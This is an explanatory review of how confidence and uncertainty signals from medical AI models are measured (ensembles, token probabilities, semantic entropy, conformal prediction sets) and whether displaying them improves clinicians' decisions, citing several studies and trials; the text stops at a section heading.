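An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately for the same task, often on the same data but from different random starting points. Suppose five classifiers estimate the chance of cancer for two patients:

| | Five estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 48%, 50%, 50%, 51%, 51% | 50% |
| Patient B | 5%, 10%, 50%, 90%, 95% | 50% |

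For patient A, all the classifiers indicate that the image fits either answer, which suggests case uncertainty. For patient B, the classifiers give different answers because the training data did not settle the question. This is model uncertainty. A clinician who sees only the average of the classifiers' outputs cannot tell which kind of uncertainty is present.

Some research measures also hide it. In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) approximated an ensemble with less computation by running one skin-lesion classifier 30 times with random parts of the network switched off. One of their measures of uncertainty was the entropy, or spread, of the averaged prediction, which would be identical for patients A and B.

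An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single model, and the benefit is uncertain. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites comparisons in which such methods did not consistently beat the confidence score of a single network. The five models can also make the same mistake. For example, if the training images include no examples of a rare tumour, all five may confidently call it benign.

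### Token probability

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it chooses can serve as a confidence signal. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes this probability when it answers.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared token probability with stated confidence in nine models on 2,522 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. The main tests ran in May and June 2024.

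| | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, worst to best model | 0.51 to 0.70 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| Brier score, worst to best model | 0.42 to 0.10 | 0.35 to 0.09 |
| GPT-4o: wrong answers below the cut-off | 74% | 87% |
| GPT-4o: right answers below the cut-off | 34% | 21% |

The last two rows show the practical gain from using token probability. For each signal, the researchers chose the cut-off that best separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones. A doctor who checked only the answers below the cut-off would catch more errors with token probability and recheck fewer right answers. The researchers chose and tested the cut-offs on the same questions, so both signals would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

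Token probability gave lower Brier scores than stated confidence for every model, but for GPT-4o the scores were close (0.09 and 0.10). Some of the larger models had a smaller calibration error with stated confidence. On exam questions from mainland China, token probability was only slightly better than chance for two small models (0.56 and 0.59). Raw token probabilities are also poor estimates of the chance that an answer is correct. GPT-4's best cut-off was 100% after rounding, so even a token probability of 99% was a sign of doubt. A hospital would have to rescale these probabilities before displaying them.

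Token probability is harder to use with free text, because the model may split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" even when it isn't uncertain about the diagnosis. Some developers also withhold token probabilities, so the researchers had to leave out Claude and Gemini models.

The advantage disappeared on hospital records. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) turned the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 patients into text. They asked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, whether each patient had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. Average discrimination was 0.50 for token probability and 0.51 for stated confidence, so both were about as good as guessing. A conventional classifier trained on the same records did better on all three conditions.

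The token probabilities all lay between 32.3% and 33.7%. Because 43% of the patients had sepsis, these nearly constant probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.07 for sepsis, slightly better than the trained classifier's 0.09, even though they were useless for identifying who was ill. However, Gao and colleagues measured whether the models gave higher probabilities to sick patients than to healthy ones, not whether they were more confident in right answers. The models may have been unable to diagnose these conditions from a list of numbers, in which case no way of measuring their confidence would have helped.

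### Asking the same question many times

If a model names a different disease each time a doctor asks, the doctor has reason to doubt all the answers. Simple counting would treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as a disagreement, so researchers first group the answers by meaning. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 706 questions about radiology images, 15 times each, at a setting that makes answers vary. The same model then compared the answers in pairs and grouped those that implied each other. The spread of the groups is their entropy:

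entropy = −sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × log₁₀ of that share)

The entropy is 0 if all 15 answers mean the same and about 1.18 if all 15 differ. The researchers discarded questions with an entropy above 0.3. They would keep a question even if the model gave one diagnosis nine times and another six times, since its entropy would be 0.29.

GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 that passed. For GPT-4.1, the paper reports a rise from 54.8% to 63.8% on 499 questions. The 63.8% is probably a misprint for 68.3%, which is what the paper's separate results for its two datasets imply.

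Most of GPT-4o's gain in accuracy came from filtering out the harder kinds of question. In one dataset, only 11 of the 125 questions about which abnormality an image showed passed the filter, and GPT-4o got 4 of those right. Most of the questions that passed asked about the type of scan, the plane or the organ. This change in the mix of questions would have raised overall accuracy to about 70% even if GPT-4o's accuracy on each kind had stayed the same. A filter should remove questions that a model cannot answer, but radiologists rarely need help with questions as basic as whether a scan is an MRI. In the other dataset, which asked for a diagnosis, the filter kept 29 of 206 cases, and GPT-4o was right in about half of them.

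### Why a consistent model can be consistently wrong

One of GPT-4o's wrong answers, "Noncontrast MRI", had an entropy of 0. Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how it divides its probability among answers, but adds no evidence about the patient. If a model has learned a misleading pattern and assigns 97% probability to the wrong diagnosis, all 15 answers will be that diagnosis about 63% of the time.

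*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied such errors on general science and trivia questions. It classed an error as self-consistent if 15 repeated answers all meant the same as the model's original wrong answer. The entropy method's discrimination was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the errors varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were self-consistent. The low scores follow almost by definition, because the method measures variation between answers and self-consistent errors have none. More importantly, larger models made fewer varying errors than smaller models but about as many self-consistent ones, so a larger share of their remaining errors could not be detected by the method.

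*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used results from students who had asked GPT-4.1 hard graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% across all questions, so high agreement was only weak evidence that an answer was correct. The students had not recorded which versions of the models they used, but a smaller rerun with a known version also found high agreement without higher accuracy.

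The problem may be worse in models that reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same two models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On ten-option questions, the larger model's wrong answers matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 59% without it. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so this finding is not a reason to prefer models without reasoning. But 15 identical answers from a reasoning model are weaker evidence that the answer is right than they seem. In the smaller model, a high token probability could also be a sign of a right answer with reasoning off and of a wrong answer with reasoning on.

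### Asking a different model

A second model can catch a self-consistent error, one that the first model repeats when asked the same question again, if the second model makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. They trained a small network to detect errors from the first model's internal activity, then added the internal activity of a second model reading the same answer. This raised discrimination on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. A hospital cannot use this method with a commercial model whose internal activity it cannot see, but it can put the same question to another company's model or ask that model to rate the answer.

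Suppose a model gives a consistent answer to each of 1,000 questions and is right on 900. A second model agrees with 800 of the right answers and repeats 10 of the 100 wrong ones. A doctor checks the 190 disagreements and finds 90 errors. The other 810 answers contain 10 errors, or about 1%. If the second model had repeated 50 of the wrong answers, nearly 6% of the answers the models agreed on would be wrong.

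The method's value therefore depends on how many mistakes the two models share. In an exploratory test, Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Neither study used clinical questions, but models trained on the same outdated guideline may well share the errors it causes.

A rating is also less reliable than an independent answer if the second model is easily swayed by the first. Raters can raise false alarms, as Gemini did when it graded answers in Shin and colleagues' study.

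### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. *Just how sure are you?* did this with two small models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. The researchers had each model answer every training question ten times and used the share of right answers as its target confidence. A model that was right seven times out of ten should say 70%. They also replaced the image with a black square and shuffled the text of the options, so that the model would learn to lower its confidence when it lost evidence it needed. Another part of the training kept the model's answers close to those of the original model.

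The table shows the results for MedGemma-4B, which the researchers trained on questions from the first dataset only. The last column is a benchmark, the Brier score the model would get if it stated its average accuracy every time.

| Dataset | Accuracy after training | ECE, before and after | Discrimination, before and after | Brier score after training | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
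| OmniMedVQA (used in training) | 80.5% | 0.146, 0.184 | 0.63, 0.93 | 0.111 | 0.157 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445, 0.097 | 0.53, 0.64 | 0.243 | 0.249 |
| MedXpertQA (multi-step reasoning) | 23.4% | 0.656, 0.184 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.257 | 0.179 |

On questions like those in its training, the model's confidence became very good at separating right answers from wrong ones, although its calibration error rose slightly. On PMC-VQA, the model did little better than it would have by giving the same confidence for every answer. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, it was much less overconfident, but its confidence still did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Giving every answer a confidence of 23% would have produced a better Brier score on that set.

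Training takes thousands of questions and access to the model's weights, so it is mainly a job for developers. Once trained, the model generates only one answer per question, so it uses much less compute than repeated sampling. A hospital would still need to know whether its questions resemble those in the first dataset or the last.

### Lists of diagnoses with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single diagnosis with a prediction set, a list that contains the true diagnosis in a chosen share of cases. It works with any model that gives a probability for each diagnosis.

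Suppose a hospital wants its lists to contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients. It takes 99 past cases that the model did not see in training and gives each a score:

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the true diagnosis

Each case's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the true diagnosis, so a probability of 0.95 gives a score of 0.05, and a probability of 0.10 gives a score of 0.90. The hospital sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If this score is 0.85, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15 for each new patient, because those diagnoses would score 0.85 or less.

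If a patient's two most likely diagnoses have probabilities of 0.82 and 0.10, the list contains only the first. For a patient whose diagnoses have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, it contains the first three.

This works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. If the model's probabilities are inaccurate, the lists become longer or less useful, but on average they still contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time.

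Coverage is also averaged over different possible sets of past cases. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that coverage in practice can fall below the target. With 99 past cases, a hospital's true coverage would typically be about 3 percentage points above or below 90%, and more cases would reduce this difference.

### What the guarantee does not promise

The most common misreading of conformal prediction is that a particular patient's list has a 90% chance of containing the true diagnosis. In the statistics blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica criticizes a Nature Medicine commentary for describing the method as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". No method can guarantee coverage for each individual without further assumptions.

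The shortfall can affect the patients who most need an accurate list. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. The lists could contain the true diagnosis for 92% of white patients and only 62% of black patients, and still meet the 90% target overall. In their own test on seven skin conditions, the lists contained the true diagnosis more often than the target rate for harmless moles and less often for melanomas. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) found a similar pattern on everyday photographs, where standard lists met the target overall but fell short on the kinds of images the classifier often got wrong.

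A hospital can reduce this problem by setting a separate threshold for each group, as Lu and colleagues did for skin types. It could also set one for melanoma using only past melanoma cases. But each threshold needs its own past cases, and a hospital may have few for a rare disease.

The guarantee also fails when the population changes. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a classifier to find tumour tissue in slides from three clinics. Its lists met the coverage target on new slides from those clinics but not on slides from two others. They also missed the target on slides from the original clinics when the researchers changed the proportion of slides with tumours. Recalculating the threshold from 1,000 of the new clinics' images restored coverage there.

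Coverage can fall sharply. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a Covid-19 case study, coverage ranged from 84% to nearly 100% in validation and from 12% to 100% afterwards. But an analyst of health insurance claims commented under Jessica's post that coverage in their work had held up through the pandemic.

Some papers also describe the conformal score as a measure of how unusual a patient is, which Jessica lists as another misreading. The score reflects only the probabilities the model gives. If a classifier gives one label a 99% probability for an image unlike any it has seen, it will still produce a short list of possible labels.

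An empty list is confusing because it can appear even when no diagnosis has been ruled out. Under the 0.15 threshold, for example, a patient with ten possible diagnoses at 10% each would get an empty list. Other versions of the method avoid this by adding diagnoses from most to least probable until their total probability passes a threshold.

For a yes-or-no question, the list can be little more than "yes", "no" or "either". A tool could meet a 90% target by answering "either" for 90% of patients and giving only the wrong answer for the other 10%. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped their seven skin conditions as benign or malignant, most of the lists included both.

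### Which kind of uncertainty each method detects

The table follows mainly from how the methods work, since few experiments have separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

| Method | Case uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled score | Yes, as part of one percentage | Only as an average over the past cases |
| Ensemble | Yes, if the models agree on a middling probability | Yes, if the models disagree |
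| Token probability or repeated answers | Yes, if the model spreads its probability over several answers | Sometimes, but the signal looks the same |
| A second, different model | Poorly | Yes, unless both models have the same gap |
| Prediction set | Yes, as a longer list | Sometimes, but the signal looks the same |

If a language model gives two diagnoses equally often, the doctor cannot tell from the split whether the patient's findings fit both or the model has too little knowledge of either. The doctor can test this by adding the result of an examination that should distinguish the two diagnoses. If the answers stay split, the model probably lacks the knowledge to use the result.

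### What a hospital should check first

Before displaying any confidence signal, a hospital should run the tool in the background on its own recent patients, with the same software version, prompts and scanners that staff will use. The patients should be consecutive, because a hand-picked set would have the wrong base rate. With 400 cases that have a reference standard, the hospital could use 200 to rescale the scores or set the conformal threshold and the other 200 to test the result.

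The hospital should compare confidence with accuracy in each range of scores. If 100 answers each have 90% confidence and 80 are right, the gap is probably real, since chance alone would typically move the result by only about 3 points. The hospital should then count how many of the errors are in the fifth of answers with the lowest confidence. If that fifth contains only about a fifth of the errors, the scores don't help in choosing which answers to check.

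A hospital needs to count the tool's results separately for each dangerous diagnosis and each patient group. If 2% of patients have a disease, 400 consecutive cases will include about eight patients with it, too few to show how often the tool confidently misses it. The hospital would have to add older confirmed cases for this check but leave them out when it rescales the tool's scores.

It should also record what clinicians concluded before they saw the output, and measure the tool's accuracy only in cases where the two conflict. As in the earlier example, that accuracy may be well below the overall accuracy, and a percentage that is right on average would then mislead the doctor during a conflict.

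Someone should review every error the tool made at its highest confidence, since rescaling would still rank these errors above correct answers with lower scores. The hospital should repeat all these checks after a software update, a new scanner or a change in the patients it receives. If the tool's high-confidence answers are wrong as often as its low-confidence ones, the hospital should not display the confidence score, because accurate rescaling would give every patient roughly the same percentage.

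## Does showing the model's uncertainty improve clinicians' decisions?

Showing the model's uncertainty probably improves clinicians' decisions if high uncertainty is a good indicator of wrong advice, but the most direct evidence is one small trial. Researchers more often measure how much clinicians trust a tool, how fast they work or how rarely they reject its advice, all of which can improve while decisions get worse.

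### A trial of warning colours

In the earlier trial of planted errors, doctors had no hint about which recommendations to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such a hint in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

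Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case, and a number and traffic light rating each recommendation. Reviewers graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

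The interval is wide, ranging from a benefit that would hardly matter to one about as large as the harm that planted errors did in the earlier trial. As in that trial, the score covers more than the final diagnosis, so a gain of 7.6 points doesn't mean that 7.6% more patients would have received the right diagnosis.

The average probably understates how much the signals helped on the three cases with planted errors. If they helped only on those cases, the gain there was about 15 points. Physicians who never opened a recommendation also never saw its signal, which would have reduced the difference between the groups.

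The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences explains how the light worked. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%. With an invented benchmark accuracy of 85%, the rule would work like this:

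| Three confidence ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |
| 95%, 90%, 90% | 92% | Orange |
| 95%, 90%, 75% | 87% | Orange |
| 95%, 90%, 40% | 75% | Red |

A single model can turn the light red if its confidence is low enough. Green should be rare, because it requires complete certainty from all three models. Most sound advice would probably get an orange light, so in practice the physician learns mainly whether the light is red. If confidence rarely falls below 90% in all three models, as is common with overconfident models, the light will almost never turn red.

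The light is a second opinion as well as a confidence signal, because two of the three models rating the recommendations come from other companies. The third, GPT-5.1, was rating its own recommendations. This probably mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes and might well repeat them, and the other two models may share some of them. The light may therefore detect planted errors better than real ones.

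The trial also doesn't show which part of the display helped. Learning that ChatGPT is sometimes wrong might have been enough to make physicians check every recommendation more carefully. To separate the effects, researchers would need four groups: one with no extra information, one with the benchmark accuracy, one with the light and one with both. This matters to hospitals because a line stating the benchmark accuracy takes almost no effort to add, whereas the light requires three more model ratings for every recommendation.

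### When the light is wrong

A light can be a reassuring colour when the advice is wrong, or red when it is right. The registration lists comparing the effects by colour as a secondary aim, but the reported figure of 7.6 points combines all the cases, so it cannot show what happened to physicians whom the light misled.

In an invented example, an AI tool answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 200 wrong. Without an uncertainty light, doctors accept 50% of the wrong answers and reject 10% of the right ones. A red light makes them more sceptical, so they accept 20% of the wrong answers and reject 30% of the right ones. Any other colour makes them less sceptical, so they accept 70% of the wrong answers and reject 5% of the right ones.

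| | No light | Light that detects most errors | Light that turns red at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lights on wrong advice | | 160 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Red lights on right advice | | 80 of 800 | 200 of 800 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 100 | 60 | 115 |
| Right advice rejected | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| Doctors' final answers that are wrong | 180 | 120 | 205 |

The last two columns have the same display and the same doctors, and differ only in the light's discrimination. The display prevents 60 errors in one and causes 25 in the other, which is the practical reason to test a signal on local cases before anyone sees it.

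Even the good light harms some patients. It fails to turn red on 40 wrong answers. Doctors check these answers less carefully and accept 28 of them, compared with 20 if there were no light. A hospital could reasonably accept that trade-off, but the display would likely make the remaining errors harder to notice.

The trial's error rate also made red lights look unusually reliable. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark an error. If only 5% are wrong, 30% do. A red light is still useful then, because it raises the chance of an error sixfold. But doctors who find that seven out of ten red lights are false alarms may start to ignore them, as hospital staff do with other alerts.

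### More trust is not the goal

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that outlines infected tissue on MRI scans of the spine and adds a coloured map showing where the outline is least certain. Nine physicians reviewed 30 cases each, half with the map and half without. With the map, their average trust in the AI rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds.

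Neither result shows that the physicians made better decisions, because the researchers did not measure whether the physicians accepted good outlines and corrected bad ones. A third of the 30 cases came from the group with the poorest outlines. A useful map should have reduced trust on those cases, but an average over all 30 cannot show whether it did.

The physicians also rated the outlines higher when they had the map (3.7 compared with 3.4), although the map does not change the outlines. It may have made the whole tool look more impressive. Trust rose most among the residents, who have the least experience to help them catch an error the map misses. However, there were only three physicians at each level, so the difference could reflect individual personalities.

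The map did contain useful information. It flagged the faulty region in four of the five cases where the AI failed badly, which is promising, but five cases are far too few to give a reliable rate. In the 50 test patients, about one in ten of the outlines it classed as reliable were poor. Duan and colleagues suggest sending such "reliable" cases straight to automatic measurement and surgical planning. At that rate, about one in ten would go forward with a poor outline that no doctor had been prompted to check.

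Showing uncertainty can also have almost no effect. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians judged whether images showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They worked first without AI, then with its diagnoses, and finally with its explanations and degree of certainty as well.

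| Average rating by clinicians | AI certain | AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own diagnosis, certainty hidden | 7.54 | 7.47 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis, certainty shown | 7.82 | 7.69 |
| Trust in the AI, certainty hidden | 6.74 | 6.67 |
| Trust in the AI, certainty shown | 6.95 | 6.96 |

When the clinicians could see how certain the AI was, they were 0.13 points more confident on images where it was certain than on images where it was not. The difference was 0.07 points when they could not see the AI's certainty, perhaps because the images it was certain about were easier for everyone, so the display can account for only about 0.06 points. The display had no apparent effect on trust, which was the same whether the AI was certain or not.

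Clinicians' trust depended far more on whether the AI agreed with them. Across the two rounds with AI, their average trust was 7.55 when they agreed with its diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not. Confidence signals may therefore help little in conflicts, because a clinician who distrusts the AI whenever it disagrees may pay little attention to how certain it is. However, trust ratings do not measure whether clinicians followed the advice, and some may have followed it more often when the AI was certain without any change in their trust.

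The final round also shows that trust and confidence can be misleading measures of success. Compared with the AI diagnosis alone, the fuller display raised clinicians' confidence by 12% and their trust by 18%. Their accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, rose from 72.3% to 73.2%, which could easily be due to chance. Their agreement with the AI's wrong diagnoses rose from 63% to 68%, which could also be due to chance.

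### Fewer overrides can mean more errors

Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report that their framework cut the rate at which clinicians override AI diagnoses from 87.64% to 33.29%. No clinician overrode anything. The researchers took 6,689 heart and circulation cases from the records of a Boston hospital, all from between 2001 and 2012, and had the language model Qwen 2.5 produce diagnoses. A formula then decided which of them counted as accepted:

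score = a × model's stated confidence + b × similarity to the recorded diagnosis + c × length score

The weights a, b and c depended on the model's self-reported clarity of explanation. A diagnosis counted as overridden if its score fell below a threshold. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the weights and thresholds, and these adjustments produced the fall from 87.64% to 33.29%.

The researchers built the formula on the rule that clinicians accept confident advice, so its results cannot show whether clinicians do this. They report that only 1.7% of diagnoses with at least 90% confidence were overridden, compared with 99.3% of those below 80%, but these figures come from the formula and do not measure doctors' behaviour.

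The rule for diagnoses that the model rated as well explained is worth working through. The weights were 0.5 for confidence, 0.3 for similarity and 0.2 for length, with a threshold of 0.55. Take a diagnosis of suitable length with a confidence score of 0.9 and a similarity of only 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68

The formula accepts the AI's answer because the model is confident, the answer is the right length, and the model rated its own explanation highly. Yet the answer bears almost no resemblance to the diagnosis in the patient's record. A doctor who accepted it for the same reasons would be showing automation bias. A doctor who is still making the diagnosis also could not calculate the formula's similarity term, because it compares the AI's answer with the hospital's final diagnosis.

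Yu and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and plan to compare the formula with physicians' real decisions. That comparison would be more useful, but a low override rate would still be the wrong goal. In the earlier example of 100 conflicts, if the display had led clinicians to accept all of the model's advice, overrides would have fallen from 39 to zero, but correct answers would also have fallen from 69 to 60.

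Overrides are worth reducing when the rejected advice is mostly right, as it was for the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment. A hospital needs to know how often the rejected advice was correct to judge whether a fall in overrides is an improvement.

### Do lists of possible diagnoses help?

A prediction set lists one answer when the model is confident and several when it is not. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested these sets in a randomized trial (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024). People who saw them were more accurate than people who saw fixed-length lists that contained the right answer just as often.

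The comparison isolates the value of varying the list's length. A list that always has three entries doesn't indicate how certain the model is, and on easy questions it adds two distracting entries. But beating a fixed list is a modest achievement, because most clinical tools show a single answer or a probability instead.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues at Northwestern University (2024) compared prediction sets with the model's single best label and with fixed-length lists. On easy images, people did no better with prediction sets than with the other displays, and sometimes did worse. The sets helped most on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were short.

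The coverage guarantee can fail on unfamiliar images, so the lists presumably helped there by offering plausible alternatives to a wrong first guess. That would favour lists in general, though a long list leaves the reader to do most of the narrowing down.

Both experiments tested people recruited online, not clinicians, on everyday labelling tasks where one mistake is usually as bad as another. A doctor may already know enough to rule out half the list, can order a test to settle the rest, and must worry far more about missing some diseases than others. So although the experiments are good evidence that people can use a list whose length varies, they only weakly support the claim that a cardiologist would decide better with one.

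Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, examine the theory and find no clear link between a list's coverage and what a decision-maker needs. They compare lists with calibrated probabilities, which tell an ideal decision-maker how to balance the risks. A list discards much of that information. Suppose a tool lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%, and three patients have chest pain:

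| | Heart attack | Acid reflux | Something else | List on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 50% | 46% | 4% | Heart attack, reflux |
| Patient B | 16% | 80% | 4% | Heart attack, reflux |
| Patient C | 10% | 86% | 4% | Reflux |

Patients A and B get the same list, although A is three times as likely to be having a heart attack. Patient C's list is more worrying because it leaves out heart attack, and its single entry makes the case look settled. If missing a heart attack is ten times as bad as an unnecessary test, the doctor should test anyone whose chance of having one is above 9%, which includes patient C.

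The tool could still meet its coverage target, because the target measures how often the true diagnosis is on the list, not how much harm an omission does. Developers could lower the cut-off for dangerous diseases, though this would make the lists longer for everyone. Showing the percentages beside the diagnoses would also solve the problem, if the tool showed every dangerous disease whose probability is above the threshold for testing.

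A prediction set, which lists possible answers without percentages, can help when the model's percentages may be wrong. A doctor who takes poorly calibrated percentages literally will weigh the risks wrongly. The set will still include the correct answer at the intended rate, averaged across patients, as long as new patients resemble those used to calibrate it. It also spares the doctor from deciding what 16% means for a particular patient, which is difficult. An ideal decision-maker with calibrated probabilities would not need the set, so the choice depends partly on whether the percentages are accurate for the hospital's own patients, which the hospital can test. If they are, it gains little by hiding them.

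### What clinicians say they want

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 American prescribers what an AI system should show when it hands them a case. Three quarters were physicians and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. They read about one case in which the evidence did not favour any single treatment, and another in which the system had data on too few similar patients. These correspond to case uncertainty and model uncertainty, though the survey did not use those terms.

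| Preferred display | Case uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options, each with a confidence score | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

About 60% said that the two cases called for fundamentally different approaches. Their preferences make sense. If several treatments are reasonable, a summary of them helps the clinician choose with the patient. If the system has no relevant experience, its suggestions may be little better than guesses. LaRocco and colleagues argue that hiding those suggestions protects clinicians from automation bias when that bias would do the most damage.

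But nearly 37% still wanted to see options when the model was uncertain, and some wrote that they wanted it to show the options and also decline to recommend one. This is not unreasonable either, because even a system with poor information may list a treatment the clinician had forgotten, and a clinician who knows how weak the suggestion is may be able to use it safely.

The survey concerned software that issues prescriptions without a doctor's review and refers only uncertain cases to a doctor. More than 83% of respondents opposed such software for new prescriptions, and people who dislike a system may prefer that it show less information. Clinicians using an ordinary advisory tool might answer differently. Most respondents also came from one university hospital system.

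More importantly, nobody in the survey made a decision with either display, and clinicians can prefer a display that makes them less accurate. The spinal tuberculosis study shows that approval can rise without any evidence about whether decisions were correct. To establish a benefit, researchers would have to give clinicians cases of both kinds, assign the displays at random and check the decisions against a reference standard.

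Many common uncertainty signals don't separate model uncertainty from case uncertainty, so a system can't use them to choose between the two displays. If it treats model uncertainty as case uncertainty, it will present two poorly supported options as though both were reasonable.

### Choosing between numbers, words, colours, lists and silence

No trial described here compares all five displays on the same clinicians and cases, so any ranking is partly guesswork.

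| Display | Evidence about people's decisions | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Radiologists gained nothing on average from AI probabilities | An overconfident number looks precise |
| Words | No direct comparison with numbers in these studies | Two readers understand "likely" differently |
| Colour | Physicians did better in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, with other information added | A reassuring colour reduces checking |
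| Prediction set | Some benefit, but only among people recruited online | It can omit an unlikely but dangerous disease |
| Abstention | Indirect, from cases where uncertain advice did harm | The doctor gets no help on hard cases |

Percentages contain the most information, but the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did not use it well. Yu and colleagues also cite a breast cancer study in which high AI confidence scores made clinicians rely too much on the tool and reduced their accuracy, while low scores made them slower and more cautious.

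A percentage can also come with an interval. A risk of 30% with an interval from 25% to 35% is a fairly firm estimate. If the interval runs from 5% to 70%, the model can't estimate the risk for such patients precisely, and a further test may be more useful. A randomized study registered by the University of California, San Francisco will test whether adding 95% confidence intervals to AI predictions makes clinicians more accurate at diagnosing patients with chest pain or breathlessness.

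Words are quicker to read than intervals, but a hospital that uses them has to define them. If "probable" covers everything from 60% to 90%, one doctor may treat it as a strong recommendation and another as a reason to wait. Colours are even less precise. In the invented traffic-light example, an average rating of 84% would be red and 86% orange, while 86% and 99% would look identical. Still, colours are quick to read and direct attention to the cases that most need it. Showing the number beside the colour, as Qazi and colleagues did, preserves the detail.

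The best argument for abstention also comes from the radiologists' results. Uncertain AI predictions made them less accurate, so a tool that withheld those predictions might have kept the benefit of the confident ones without this harm. This is an inference, because nobody tested such a tool on them. A radiologist might take a blank screen to mean that the AI found nothing wrong, so the tool would have to show that it had withheld a prediction.

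Abstention can also remove most of a tool's value. Wienholt and colleagues' filter, for example, left GPT-4o answering mostly basic questions about radiology images. Before allowing a tool to abstain, a hospital should count how many of its difficult cases the tool would still answer, and how many of those answers would be right.

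## Do explanations, advice format and order of consultation help?

Explanations, the format of the advice and the order of consultation all affect how clinicians use AI advice, but none reliably protects them from bad advice. Explanations have mostly helped when the advice was right. Lists of options have not improved on a single recommendation. Doctors who consulted an AI tool before forming their own view did at least as well as those who consulted it afterwards, though the tool was rarely wrong. In Kenyan clinics, an AI checker running in the background improved recorded diagnoses but did not clearly improve patients' health.

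### When the explanation exposes a faulty model

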